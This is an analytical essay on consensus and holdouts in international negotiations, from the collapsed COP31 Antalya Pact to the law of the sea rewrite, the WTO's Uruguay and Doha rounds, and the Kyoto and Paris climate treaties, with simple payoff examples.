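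The plenary met early on Sunday afternoon, when delegations were already leaving for the airport. Under the draft rules, two thirds of the parties must be present for a decision. Kurum had barely begun to introduce the pact when the European Union asked for the floor and rejected it, so he could not gavel it through quickly, as Fabius and Babayev had done with theirs. When Ghana's environment minister spoke for the African Group, Kurum cut her off after about a minute to finish his own introduction. He later apologised. The chair of the group, which represents 54 countries, told Kurum that he had not shown them respect.

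Kurum had said that "everyone can find themselves in this text". After the objections, he told delegates that there was no agreement and the decisions had therefore not been adopted, according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). He ruled out another draft.

At least 32 countries rejected the pact, by Carbon Brief's count, most of them members of the European Union. No chair had overruled a group nearly that large, and the pact relied on European money. In a vote under a two-thirds rule, however, 32 states would have fallen well short of the 67 needed to block it. Panama had demanded majority voting at the same conference, but a majority might then have adopted a pact that Panama refused to endorse. About 130 countries had signed a letter asking that the outcome reflect the Dubai commitment, and the pact would have failed if all of them had voted against it.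 But Allan observes that signing a letter is easy, and far fewer objected when the time came.

### What survived

Delegates adopted some decisions on the nights of 20 and 21 November, before the pact came to the floor, and others on the Sunday. Chatterjee and Kung list decisions on climate finance, help for workers and communities in the move to clean energy, national adaptation plans, an adaptation fund and seven technology issues. Delegates did not adopt the texts on cutting emissions or on the content of national targets, which went onto the next session's agenda along with the item on decision-making.

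Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls several of the surviving outcomes fairly limited or procedural. They survived because nobody had tied them to the pact. If the talks had been a single undertaking, the European objection would have blocked the adaptation plans too. The electricity target also continued outside the negotiations, where around 80 countries signed up to it voluntarily.

Some observers therefore say the failure was smaller than it looked. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, argues that it exposed the weakness of cover decisions rather than of the talks, and two climate researchers quoted by Carbon Brief point out that such texts have always been additions to the formal negotiations. Hoffmann (2026), in *Bad COP, Good COP*, had begun an essay calling for an end to the conferences, but now thinks the bad outcome may have saved them as an institution. But Nepal's delegation said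 that going home without a cover decision was good for nobody (Al-Monitor, *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal*, 2026).

### Two accounts of the blame

According to Carbon Brief, the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Chatterjee and Kung instead blame the European Union. They say it threatened to walk out unless the text named the move away from fossil fuels, and so pushed developing countries past what they could accept. They also say many of those countries were ready to adopt a pact already tilted towards European priorities.

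The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over whether to count the European Union's public refusal of the final draft or Saudi Arabia's private refusal of an earlier wording. Bowen told Australian television that the Saudis had said "these words must be out", according to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #7*, and the head of OPEC later defended the text and said that oil producers had been willing to accept it. Under consensus, a state that gets its way during drafting has no need to object at the end, and the blame falls on whoever dislikes the result. The number of objectors in the closing plenary is therefore a poor measure of who blocked what.

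Finance complicates both accounts. The African Group complained that rich countries wanted strong words on emissions without committing a firm sum of money. A package that paired the fossil fuel wording with 120 billion dollars for adaptation might have won over many of the states that opposed the wording. It might not have won over Saudi Arabia, which does not need the money, and one determined objector would have been enough to block the deal unless Kurum had been willing to overrule it.

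### Letting a state stand aside

Overruling a state that objects antagonises it, but giving way means abandoning the negotiated text. *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a middle course. It compares how the climate talks interpret consensus with the broader meaning used by professional facilitators, who run meetings for groups that decide by agreement. In these groups, a member who dislikes a proposal but does not want to stop it can "stand aside", which puts the disagreement on record and lets the decision go ahead.

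The brief by Better Climate Governance pairs this with a high standard for formal objection. It argues that ignoring objectors leaves them with no sense of ownership, invites later obstruction and makes the rules unpredictable, because a chair may let one objection block a decision and merely note the next. Russia's conduct in 2013 fits that argument well.

States can already do something like this, as France did when it let a UN convention on bills of exchange pass and had its criticisms recorded. The proposal adds a high standard, which somebody has to apply. The standard won't restrain an objecting state that judges for itself whether its reasons are serious enough, but if the chair judges, a state that fails the test has in effect been overruled. The proposal would work best where governments have agreed beforehand what counts as a serious reason, but the parties to the climate talks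 have been unable to agree even on what consensus means.

The past disputes suggest how far it could help.

| Objector | What it wanted | Would standing aside have served? |
|---|---|---|
| Six states, Copenhagen | To stop a text written without them | No |
| Bolivia, Cancún | To stop pledges it thought too weak | Perhaps, with a formal record |
| Russia, Doha | To change the rules on surplus permits | No |
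| Nicaragua, Paris | To criticise the agreement before adoption | Yes |
| India, Baku | To speak first, and to reject the sum | Partly |
| European Union, Antalya | To stop a text without fossil fuels | No |

Standing aside suits governments that mainly want to be heard, which are also the easiest for a chair to satisfy in other ways. Fabius could have let Nicaragua speak before bringing down the gavel, and Babayev could have done the same for India. They risked offending those governments because a speech against the text might have encouraged others to object. A state announcing that it was standing aside could encourage them in the same way.

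### Signs that a deal is about to fail

Overrunning and heated arguments over procedure are weak signs that a climate conference will fail. Nearly all of these conferences overrun, including the successful ones. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation* summarises an Earth Negotiations Bulletin analysis that noted finger-pointing, points of order and quarrels over how to negotiate at Belém in 2025. The conference still adopted its main political text. The June 2026 session in Bonn was more worrying because negotiators failed to agree in numerous areas, including emission cuts and adaptation money, as Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reported. The Antalya Pact later broke down over those subjects.

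Silence from the chair is a better sign of trouble. In Paris, Fabius issued shorter drafts on two successive days, and delegations could see the disagreements shrinking. In Antalya, they saw nothing for more than two days. A chair may go quiet because a few states are close to a deal, but the other delegations then have little time to get instructions from home, and they suspect the worst.

Public refusals are also a bad sign, since a minister who has rejected something on camera suffers politically for accepting it later. On the Friday in Antalya, France and Panama led a joint press conference at which a group of countries rejected the direction of the talks. Tuvalu's climate minister called the fossil fuel wording a "red line", and on the Saturday the European commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said there would be either a good deal or none. By Sunday, Allan writes, delegations had come to the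 plenary to avoid blame for a failure they all expected. The European delegation had reporters waiting outside, and it walked out to meet them while the Arab Group was speaking.

A late plenary can also lose its quorum, even when the states that remain are ready to agree. Small delegations leave first because they book cheap flights that they cannot change. The UN biodiversity conference in Cali lost its quorum this way in November 2024. It broke off with its funding decisions unfinished and had to reconvene in Rome the following February.

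## Keeping strong states in the deal

A strong state will join a package only if the package leaves it better off than its best alternative would, and that alternative may be much better for it than having no treaty at all.

In the three-state example, the full package gives 2 points each to A (the naval state), B (the coastal state) and C (which has no coast). A gains 5 on ship passage and loses 2 on coastal resource zones and 1 on shared seabed revenue. If passage and the zones become customary law, states respect them whether or not they have joined the treaty. A and B then each get 3 points outside the treaty and only 2 inside, so both stay out. As a result, nobody shares any revenue and C ends up at −1.

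Halving the shared revenue made an earlier version of this deal work, but it fails here because A would get 2.5 points inside and still have 3 outside. Any scheme that takes anything from A makes staying out the better choice, unless members get a benefit that custom does not provide. Suppose members can use a court that protects passage and the zones, and A and B each value it at 0.75 points. With the full scheme, each would get 2.75 points by joining, so both stay out. With the half-sized scheme, each gets 3.25 and joins, and C gets 0.5.

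The other states could also make staying out worse for A. If they withheld trade worth 2 points to A, it would get only 1 point outside the deal. Or they could excuse A from paying, which would give it 3.75 points inside the deal. C would then receive only B's contribution, and B would soon ask for the same exemption. Governments rewrote the deal in the law of the sea talks, made staying out worse in the trade talks, and lowered the obligation in the climate talks.

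### The American review of the sea convention

In August 1980 the sea conference seemed close to winning an American signature. Delegations had agreed on voting in the Council, the 36-member body that would run seabed mining. The least controversial decisions would need a two-thirds majority, most others a three-quarters majority, and a few, such as measures to protect poor countries that mined the same metals on land, consensus. *Law of the Sea*, an account written soon after the conference, credits the compromise largely to the chief American negotiator, Elliot Richardson.

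A few months later the new Reagan administration announced a review of the whole draft and stopped negotiating until the review was finished. In April 1981 Tommy Koh, the conference's president, said that after the review the United States might accept the draft, ask for small changes, ask for large ones or reject any treaty. In the last two cases, he said, the conference could give up on consensus and adopt the convention by a vote without the Americans.

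In *The Draft Convention on the Law of the Sea*, Elisabeth Mann Borgese urged the conference to vote in the summer of 1981. She estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the Group of 77 already opposed giving up consensus, and expected American pressure on individual governments to win over more of them. She warned that any delay into 1982 meant certain failure, but the conference adopted the convention in April 1982. She also predicted that Western Europe could not stay out for long once ratification was certain. Most of its governments did join, but only after more than a decade and on new terms.

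Reagan announced in January 1982 that most of the draft was acceptable but that some major elements of the mining section were not, according to the Reagan Library (1982). The first American list of changes, known as the Green Book, would have rewritten nearly all of that section. The United States withdrew it and joined six allies, including Britain, Japan and West Germany, in proposing a narrower set. The United Nations record of 15 April shows what they still wanted:

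- guaranteed Council seats for the main industrial countries
- a right for groups with a special interest to block certain Council decisions
- no later amendment to the mining rules until every party had ratified it
- access for other miners to sites that the Authority's own company had left unused for ten years

Eleven smaller industrial countries, led by Norway, proposed a compromise that would guarantee the United States a seat and make amendments binding only on the states that ratified them. Only three minor points survived. Developing countries had already bargained with Richardson over the Council, and reopening the mining section would have meant making concessions twice for the same signature. *Law of the Sea* also criticises the concessions the conference made in its last days, which did not soften the American position but frustrated the Group of 77 and helped lose the Soviet bloc's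 votes.

In July, Reagan refused to sign the convention. In October, he sent Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, to Paris and London to persuade allies to reject it too, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. call to reject Sea Treaty* reported.

### Passage and zones without the treaty

On 10 March 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States and announced that the country would act in accordance with the convention's "balance of interests" on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation and overflight (Reagan Library, 1983). Under *National Security Decision Directive 83*, an internal order published by the State Department, the United States would recognise other states' rights off their coasts, as described in the convention, as long as those states recognised American rights in return.

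A and B thus made their exchange without C. Koh had argued when the convention opened for signature that its compromises formed a whole, and that states could not take the parts they liked and disregard the rest. But coastal states wanted their zones recognised, and few had a reason to refuse the American offer. By staying out, the United States gave up a seat in the new institutions and the ability to bring cases under the convention's dispute settlement system. A state with the world's largest navy probably needs a court less than others do, because it can send ships through a strait to assert its right of passage.

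### The 1994 rewrite

From 1990 the UN Secretary-General held informal consultations on the mining section, hoping to bring the industrial countries into the convention before it entered into force. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with 7 abstentions, to adopt a new agreement that changed most of what those countries had objected to.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
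|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must make it available to the Enterprise, the Authority's mining company | No such duty |
| Production | Limits on seabed output | No limits, but trade rules on subsidies apply |
| Paying for the Enterprise | Members help to finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it starts through joint ventures |
| Council votes | Three quarters for most important decisions | Consensus first, then two thirds, unless most members of one interest group object |
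| American seat | None guaranteed | One for the state with the largest economy in 1994 |
| Later changes | A review conference could bind every party | Removed |

The change in voting gave small groups of rich countries a great deal of power. Four of the 36 seats go to the largest investors in seabed mining and four to the largest consumers of the metals. Under the new rule, any three of the four investors can block a decision that the other 33 Council members support.

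A formal amendment would have needed the consent of states that had already ratified, so negotiators called the new text an agreement on "implementation". It forms one instrument with the mining section and prevails where they conflict. Any state that joined the convention afterwards automatically accepted the new agreement. States that had already ratified could sign under a simplified procedure, which bound them after a year unless they objected.

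Germany joined within three months, Japan and France in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The developing countries lost most of what they had won on mining, but those terms were worth little by then because low metal prices had put off any mining. They kept the Authority, the principle of common heritage and the reserved sites. The rewrite was easy partly because the mining terms had lost their value, which negotiators cannot count on elsewhere. The rewrite also rewarded the governments that had refused the 1982 text.

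The United States got the changes it had asked for and still did not join. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it and the convention to the Senate, where approval takes two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they opposed it, just enough to block approval. Groves (2007), in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, makes the opponents' case that Reagan would have rejected the revised treaty too.

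### Licences to mine outside the convention

The United States is now testing whether it can mine the international seabed without joining the Law of the Sea Convention. Its 1980 mining law lets an American agency license companies to mine in international waters. Congress expected a treaty to follow, and *International objectives* (2017), the section of the U.S. Code that sets out the law's aims, includes steps to take "until such a Treaty is concluded". In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under that law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days.

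The agency has since certified the application of the firm's American subsidiary, the first under the law since Trump returned to office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, complaining that the agency had published none of the relevant studies (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). Another firm, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared an earlier step in June (Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026)). The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

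The American seabed leases sold in November are in US federal waters, to which the common heritage does not extend. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) describes a company's $6 million bid for 31.5 million acres of those waters. The leases still alarmed environmental groups. In *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), Seas At Risk called on Europe to take a stand.

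Other governments have objected to the licences for international waters. In 2025 China's foreign ministry called Trump's order a violation of international law, and the head of the International Seabed Authority, Leticia Carvalho, also condemned unilateral mining. The Authority's Council then asked its legal commission to investigate whether companies were breaking the terms of their contracts with the Authority. In Canada, *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticised the American policy as a way round UN protections.

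Objections alone may not change the American calculation. The convention bars its members from recognising rights to seabed minerals that a company acquired outside it, so members could turn away the metal or refuse to process it. The United States also has fewer partners than it had in the 1980s, when it negotiated with Britain, France, West Germany and others to respect one another's mining sites. Britain, France and Germany now belong to the convention. But if a company sells its metal without trouble, the outside option becomes worth more than A's 3 points, because A also gets the minerals without sharing the revenue.

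### Closing the old trade agreement behind them

The Uruguay Round had a similar problem, but there the strong states were trying to bring others in. GATT's most-favoured-nation rule required each member to give every other member its best tariff, so a developing country could refuse the new rules on patents and services without losing the tariff cuts. Changing GATT itself would not have helped. An amendment bound only the members that accepted it, and the agreement let individual members leave but had no provision for ending it altogether, as SUNS (1990) pointed out.

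The United States and the European Community used their right to leave the GATT of 1947. In 1991 their negotiators settled on a plan they called "the power play", according to Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*. Both would withdraw and sign a new GATT that had the same substance but was legally separate. Their promise to charge their lowest tariffs would then cover only countries that accepted all of the multilateral WTO agreements.

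Suppose that signing would leave a developing country 2 points worse off overall. It could once have refused and stayed at 0. Under the new arrangement, it would lose its existing access to the American and European markets, worth 10 points, if it refused, so it signs.

Nearly all of GATT's members joined the WTO, and the old agreement ended at the close of 1995. Steinberg classes this as power-based bargaining, which uses pressure from outside the rules, here the threat of closed markets. Law-based bargaining, by contrast, leaves every state at least as well off as before and divides the gains fairly evenly. Steinberg's earlier study, *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, calls consensus under power-based bargaining "organized hypocrisy". It argues that strong states keep the rule because they learn from the discussions what others will accept, and use that information in setting the agenda.

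Weak states had tried to protect themselves against this. As Patel recounts, developing countries had insisted in 1986 that talks on services follow a legally separate track from talks on goods, so that nobody could demand a concession in one for a gain in the other. In 1987 India's ambassador still expected two separate ministerial meetings to decide on the results. The closing device removed this protection. In December 1993, with eight days left, the two powers brought their bilateral deals to Geneva and asked GATT's head, Peter Sutherland, to "multilateralise" them. Raghavan's *US, EC Press Others to Fall in Line* (1993) calls the word a euphemism for making the others accept the deals.

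Developing countries changed their tactics after the Uruguay Round. During that round, a rich country could break up a single-issue coalition by offering one member a better deal elsewhere. In the Doha Round, the coalitions took common positions on several issues at once, so each member had a reason to stay. They also had more to ask for, because rich countries now expected concessions from them. Steinberg thinks both changes helped cause the later deadlock.

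The two powers cannot easily repeat this tactic. By 2009 the European Community had trade agreements with about 40 countries and the United States had them with 15, and those agreements contained their own promises of equal treatment. These partners could keep their market access even if both powers left the WTO, so a threat to exclude them would lose its force.

The device also did not bind strong states permanently. Patel observes that small countries can retaliate mostly in theory, so they depend more than large ones on rulings that others respect. In 2009, Steinberg thought the members were too divided to restrain the appeals judges. The United States has since blocked the appointment of new judges, which has let it keep its market access as a member while avoiding final rulings on its own conduct.

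### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the United States a binding target of 7 percent below 1990 emissions and set none for developing countries. Five months before negotiators adopted it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

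The American refusal let other states demand more for taking part. To take effect, Kyoto needed 55 ratifications, including from industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrial world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4. Without both, the remaining countries could reach only 46.5 percent, so once the United States refused, Russia could decide whether the protocol took effect. The other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests, and the European Union settled terms for Russian entry to the WTO in May 2004. Russia ratified that November.

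Canada ratified the protocol with a target of 6 percent below its 1990 emissions, but by 2009 its emissions were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. This penalty had no effect on a country with no target in the next period, so Canada lost almost nothing by leaving.

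### One verb in Paris

Negotiators designed the Paris Agreement around this experience. A government must submit successive targets that it sets itself and report on them, but has no legal duty to meet them. The last obstacle was that the final draft said developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with economy-wide targets, where earlier versions had "should". American lawyers read "shall" as a new legal obligation, which would have sent the agreement to the Senate, where Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats. The secretariat read out a list of technical corrections that included changing the word back to "should", and the conference adopted the text.

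President Obama could then accept the agreement on presidential authority alone in 2016, and a later president could leave it in the same way. A party could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and then had to wait another year to leave. Trump's first withdrawal therefore took effect only on 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought the United States back in on 19 February 2021. The second withdrawal took only a year because the three years had already passed. It took effect on 27 January 2026, as 21st Century Chronicle reported.

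The United States is also leaving the 1992 framework convention, on which the Paris Agreement rests. Its withdrawal is dated 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026), so in December 2026 the country is still formally a party. No other country had announced that it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Leaving the convention makes it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, which only parties to the convention can join. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin on that approval or would need a new vote.

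Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that the United States sent no delegation to the talks in Antalya, its second absence in a row, and has stopped funding to help vulnerable countries. Every other party was due to attend. The Paris Agreement has survived, but its effect depends on what the largest emitters do. A UN report now projects 2.6 degrees of warming this century if other countries keep their pledges, 0.3 degrees more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. According to Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, the report lists the abandoned American pledge among the reasons for the increase.

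### What each tool costs

| Tool | Main case | Who came in | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the deal | Seabed agreement, 1994 | Most industrial states, but not the United States | Most of what developing countries had won on mining |
| Raise the cost of staying out | End of the Uruguay Round | Nearly all of GATT's members | Weak states' freedom to refuse, and some of their trust |
| Lower the obligation | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Nearly every state, though the United States left twice | Binding emission targets |

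Rewriting works best with governments that want to join but object to particular terms. It could not satisfy American senators who objected to the treaty as a whole. Other states also learn from it that refusing to join wins better terms, so a conference that rewrites once should expect more requests.

Treaty members can make staying out less attractive only if they control something the outsider cannot replace. The United States and Europe had this leverage over most GATT members. In the law of the sea talks, no one had it over the United States, which could already use the straits and claim its exclusive economic zone without joining the treaty. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, but the charge applies whether or not the exporting country belongs to the Paris Agreement. It therefore rewards cleaner production or a carbon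 price at home, and does little to reward membership.

Lowering the obligation is the quickest way to keep a strong state in an agreement, and the easiest to undo. The wording that let Obama join the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote also let a later president withdraw alone. Senate approval would have given the agreement a firmer place in American law, but the Senate would almost certainly have rejected it, so the practical choice in 2015 was between American membership that might not last and none at all.

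### Few states or many

All three tools are based on the assumption that a strong state has to be in the deal from the start. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned this in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They measured an agreement's depth by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. In their formal model, a group that admits states in order of their eagerness to cooperate can end up with a deeper agreement than one that includes everyone from the beginning.

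Suppose five states want emission cuts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. If all five negotiate by consensus, they agree on 10. If the two that want the deepest cuts begin alone, they can agree on 40, and later applicants must accept that figure or stay out. Once they join, they cannot weaken it without the founders' consent. The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six members to 27, with each newcomer accepting the existing body of law.

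This depends on outsiders wanting to join. The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why they may prefer to stay out when the benefits reach everyone. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a state 10 points and gives 4 points to each of 100 states, including itself. One state acting alone loses 6, two acting together lose 2 each, and three gain 2 each. A fourth would gain 6 by joining but already gains 12 without cutting. The agreement therefore stops at three members, even though each state would gain 390 if all 100 cut.

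Small obligations can therefore achieve more than large ones. If each of the 100 states cut a twentieth as much as a full member, their total cut would equal that of five full members instead of three. Barrett made this case for broad, shallow treaties in later work. But each state still does better by leaving unless the others can respond.

One response is to reserve some benefit for members. In the example, a state that joins gives up 10 points and gets back 4, a net loss of 6. If members alone received a benefit worth more than 6 points each, every state would do better by joining, whatever the others did. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, and every UN member eventually joined.

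From the 1990s, Europe and the United States also made trade deals with willing partners first. They expected the excluded countries to ask for the same terms, which they would later extend to the whole WTO. Steinberg argues that the plan backfired, because it was much harder to get China to accept terms that a small country would accept, and because each partner with its own agreement had less to fear from a failure at the WTO.

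The United States ended up outside both the Kyoto Protocol, which began with deep obligations for a few states, and the Paris Agreement, which began with shallow obligations for nearly all states. Neither treaty denied outsiders anything the United States needed. A climate club that made access to its markets depend on emission cuts might deny the United States something it needs if both Europe and China were members, but China would first have to prefer joining to staying out.

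## What to do when the package will not close

The Doha Round of trade talks ran for 14 years, almost twice as long as the Uruguay Round, and never closed. WTO members have since finished a few of its subjects separately, and some have made agreements among themselves. After similar deadlocks, negotiators on arms sales and landmines took their texts to forums that could vote.

### How the Doha Round failed

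When ministers launched the round in 2001, they agreed to treat the "conduct, conclusion and entry into force" of its results as a single undertaking. Wolfe explains that including "entry into force" implied that new rules would not apply to any member until they applied to all.

Farm exporters wanted rich countries to cut food subsidies and tariffs. Rich countries wanted large developing countries to lower industrial tariffs and open their services markets. Rich countries also hoped to add four "Singapore issues", named after the 1996 conference where they first pressed them: investment, competition policy, government purchasing, and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). Ministers postponed a decision on these issues until their next conference, in Cancún in September 2003, and said it would need "explicit consensus".

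Before Cancún, the United States and the European Union proposed a joint text on farm trade. Brazil, India, China and other developing countries thought the text protected American and European subsidies, and formed a coalition against it. On the last day the Mexican chair, Luis Ernesto Derbez, turned first to the Singapore issues. The European Union offered to drop some of them, but African and other poor countries refused to negotiate on any of them, and delegates began to walk out. Derbez closed the conference before ministers had bargained seriously over agriculture.

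Members revived the talks in July 2004 by dropping three of the four issues, leaving only trade facilitation. They then could not agree on the balance among the remaining subjects. In 2005 ministers called for a "comparably high level of ambition" in opening farm and industrial markets, but Wolfe notes that members had no agreed way to measure it. Developed countries thought progress on services depended on developing countries' offers on services, while developing countries thought it depended on developed countries' offers on farming, so each side waited for the other.

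In July 2008, about 40 ministers met in Geneva to settle the main figures. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, gave them a list of 20 topics and later reported that they had come close to agreement on 18. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, a special safeguard that would let developing countries temporarily raise farm tariffs when imports surged or prices fell.

Ministers had accepted the safeguard in principle but disagreed about when a country could use it to raise tariffs above the maximum it had promised in earlier rounds. Lamy proposed that imports must first rise 40 percent above their recent average, and the United States supported that figure. India and its allies wanted 10 percent. A country that normally imported 100,000 tonnes of rice could act at 110,000 tonnes under India's proposal but only at 140,000 under Lamy's.

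India argued that its small farmers would be ruined before imports had risen by 40 percent. The United States answered that imports into a growing economy can easily rise 10 percent in a year without any emergency, so exporters could end up with worse access than before the round. Khor (2010), in *Analysis of the Doha Negotiations and the Functioning of the World Trade Organization*, a South Centre paper sympathetic to developing countries, calls the safeguard one of the main causes of the collapse. Cotton, the twentieth topic, may have been another. The United States faced demands to cut its cotton subsidies, and some observers suspected that American negotiators were content not to reach the topic.

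The talks barely moved for the next five years. In December 2015, ministers meeting in Nairobi recorded that they no longer agreed on whether the Doha mandate still stood.

### Why the Uruguay Round closed

Consensus and the single undertaking are the usual suspects, but the Uruguay Round had both.

| | Uruguay Round | Doha Round |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus |
| Single undertaking | Yes | Yes |
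| Members taking part | 123 | 151 by 2008 |
| New organisation | The WTO | None |
| Cost of refusing the result | Losing access to the main markets | None, since existing WTO rights continued |
| Outcome | Closed after seven years | Set aside after 14 |

What countries stood to lose by refusing probably made the greatest difference, because a veto is much easier to use when the status quo is safe. The United States and the European Community had threatened to leave the old GATT, so a country that rejected the Uruguay package could not keep what it already had. In 2008 India could reject Lamy's figure and lose only the gains it might have made from the round.

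Besides market access, the Uruguay Round offered the prospect of a stronger organisation with better means of settling disputes. *Back to the future* (Wilkinson, 2017), a study of what the Doha crises did to trade governance, argues that this prospect made up for some of the weak trade terms that developing countries received. Negotiators in Doha had nothing comparable to offer because they were bargaining over tariffs and subsidies inside an organisation that already existed.

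The Doha Round's large agenda explains less of its deadlock than critics suggest. Dropping three issues did restart the talks in 2004, and many small delegations could not follow the details of the farm text. But the 2008 meeting failed over one mechanism after ministers had almost settled 18 other topics. For some countries, the agenda may have been too small. Wolfe points out that members had concluded separate agreements on telecommunications, financial services and information technology in the 1990s. Companies that had got what they wanted from those agreements had less reason to lobby for Doha, and farm reform lost allies from the Uruguay Round.

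The shift in power also mattered. China joined the WTO a month after the launch, and Brazil, India and China could hold a coalition together, which developing countries had rarely managed before. Khor reports that the United States increasingly demanded "new trade flows" into those three markets. Under the chair's draft of December 2008, developing countries would have cut farm tariffs by up to 36 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the Uruguay Round.

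In return, they were offered cuts in subsidy limits that were well above actual spending. By Khor's figures, the United States proposed in 2005 to cap its trade-distorting farm support at 22.7 billion dollars a year, when it was spending about 19.7 billion. By 2007 it was spending about 11 billion. The chair's draft lowered the cap to 14.5 billion, so the United States could have raised its 2007 spending by nearly a third and still complied. The cap would have given some protection against future increases, but it would not have opened markets straight away.

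Two rounds are too few to separate these causes with confidence. Members had closed one large package under consensus and a single undertaking, so agreement is possible under those rules, but it depends on whether every state with a veto does better by accepting.

### Taking out what is ready

In Bali in December 2013, WTO ministers took trade facilitation out of the Doha package and adopted it with smaller decisions on farming and the poorest countries. It was the first agreement among all members since the WTO began. Developing countries could set their own timetables for its customs reforms and make some reforms conditional on receiving aid.

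The Bali package also temporarily protected India from legal challenges to its public food stocks. The government buys this food from farmers at fixed prices, and the purchases can exceed India's subsidy limits. In July 2014 India refused to let members take the next legal step on trade facilitation. Wolfe and Ungphakorn note that India did not object to the trade facilitation text and was using its veto to reopen the farm decision. In November the United States agreed that the protection would last until members found a permanent solution, and India lifted its block. The trade facilitation agreement entered into force in February 2017, after two thirds of the members had accepted it.

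By adopting the agreement, members gave up some of the pressure for farm reform. In an invented example, simpler customs procedures are worth 3 points to a rich country and 1 to a poor one. The rich country loses 2 points from farm reform, and the poor one gains 4. Both measures together are worth 1 point to the rich country and 5 to the poor one. If they adopt the customs deal first, the rich country has its 3 points and no longer has a reason to accept farm reform.

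The rich country therefore prefers to split the package even if the whole package is certain to pass. The whole package is worth 5 points to the poor country and a split gives it 1 point now, so it should agree to split only if the whole package has less than a one in five chance of passing. If the rich country adds aid worth 1 point, the poor country gets 2 points now and should agree if the chance is below two in five.

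India's behaviour in 2014 makes sense in these terms, since trade facilitation was the best thing it had to bargain with. But holding it back won only a longer exemption, and members still have no permanent solution on food stocks. According to Wolfe and Ungphakorn, India blocked even a plan for further farm talks at the 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi because members would not settle the question its way. They think the exemption India wants would harm other developing countries. The chair of the farm talks has scheduled another session on food stocks, and one on the special safeguard, for January 2027 (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)).

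Members tried to keep more pressure on themselves to finish when they split the talks on fishing subsidies, which had also begun under the Doha mandate. In June 2022 they adopted the parts they could agree on, including bans on subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overfished stocks, and left out the harder question of subsidies that help fleets grow too large. The agreement entered into force in September 2025, and it will lapse after four years if members have not completed it, unless they decide to keep it.

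That deadline puts little pressure on a state that would not mind losing the first agreement. In December 2024 the chair reported that every member except India and Indonesia was ready to accept his text on the remaining subsidies, and India also wanted to reopen parts of the 2022 deal. The current chair, Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, told members on 30 November 2026 that many were eager to negotiate on a text and he hoped to start early in 2027.

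### Going ahead with the willing

Some WTO members can agree on rules among themselves but may still need every member's consent to make those rules part of the WTO. About 70 members avoided this problem in 2021, when they agreed on rules for how governments license and regulate service providers. Most of them wrote the new rules into their own lists of service commitments. Other members can delay such changes but not block them indefinitely. The drawback, according to Wolfe and Ungphakorn, is that anyone who wants to know the rules has to search through complicated national documents.

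Members could not do the same with the investment facilitation agreement, which deals with neither goods nor services alone. Its rules would make it easier for foreign companies to get the approvals they need to invest. By October 2026 it had 131 participants, 79 percent of the membership, and they had asked 12 times to add it to the WTO's rulebook. Objectors refused every time, according to *Some thinking on WTO reform* (2026), an article on Trade β Blog, run by former WTO official Ungphakorn.

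India says that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate and that deals among some members undermine an organisation meant for all. History partly supports the objectors. Campaigners at Third World Network stress that efforts to bring investment into the rulebook have failed since Cancún, and members dropped investment, among other subjects, in 2004. But the present agreement is narrower and would bind only the members that join.

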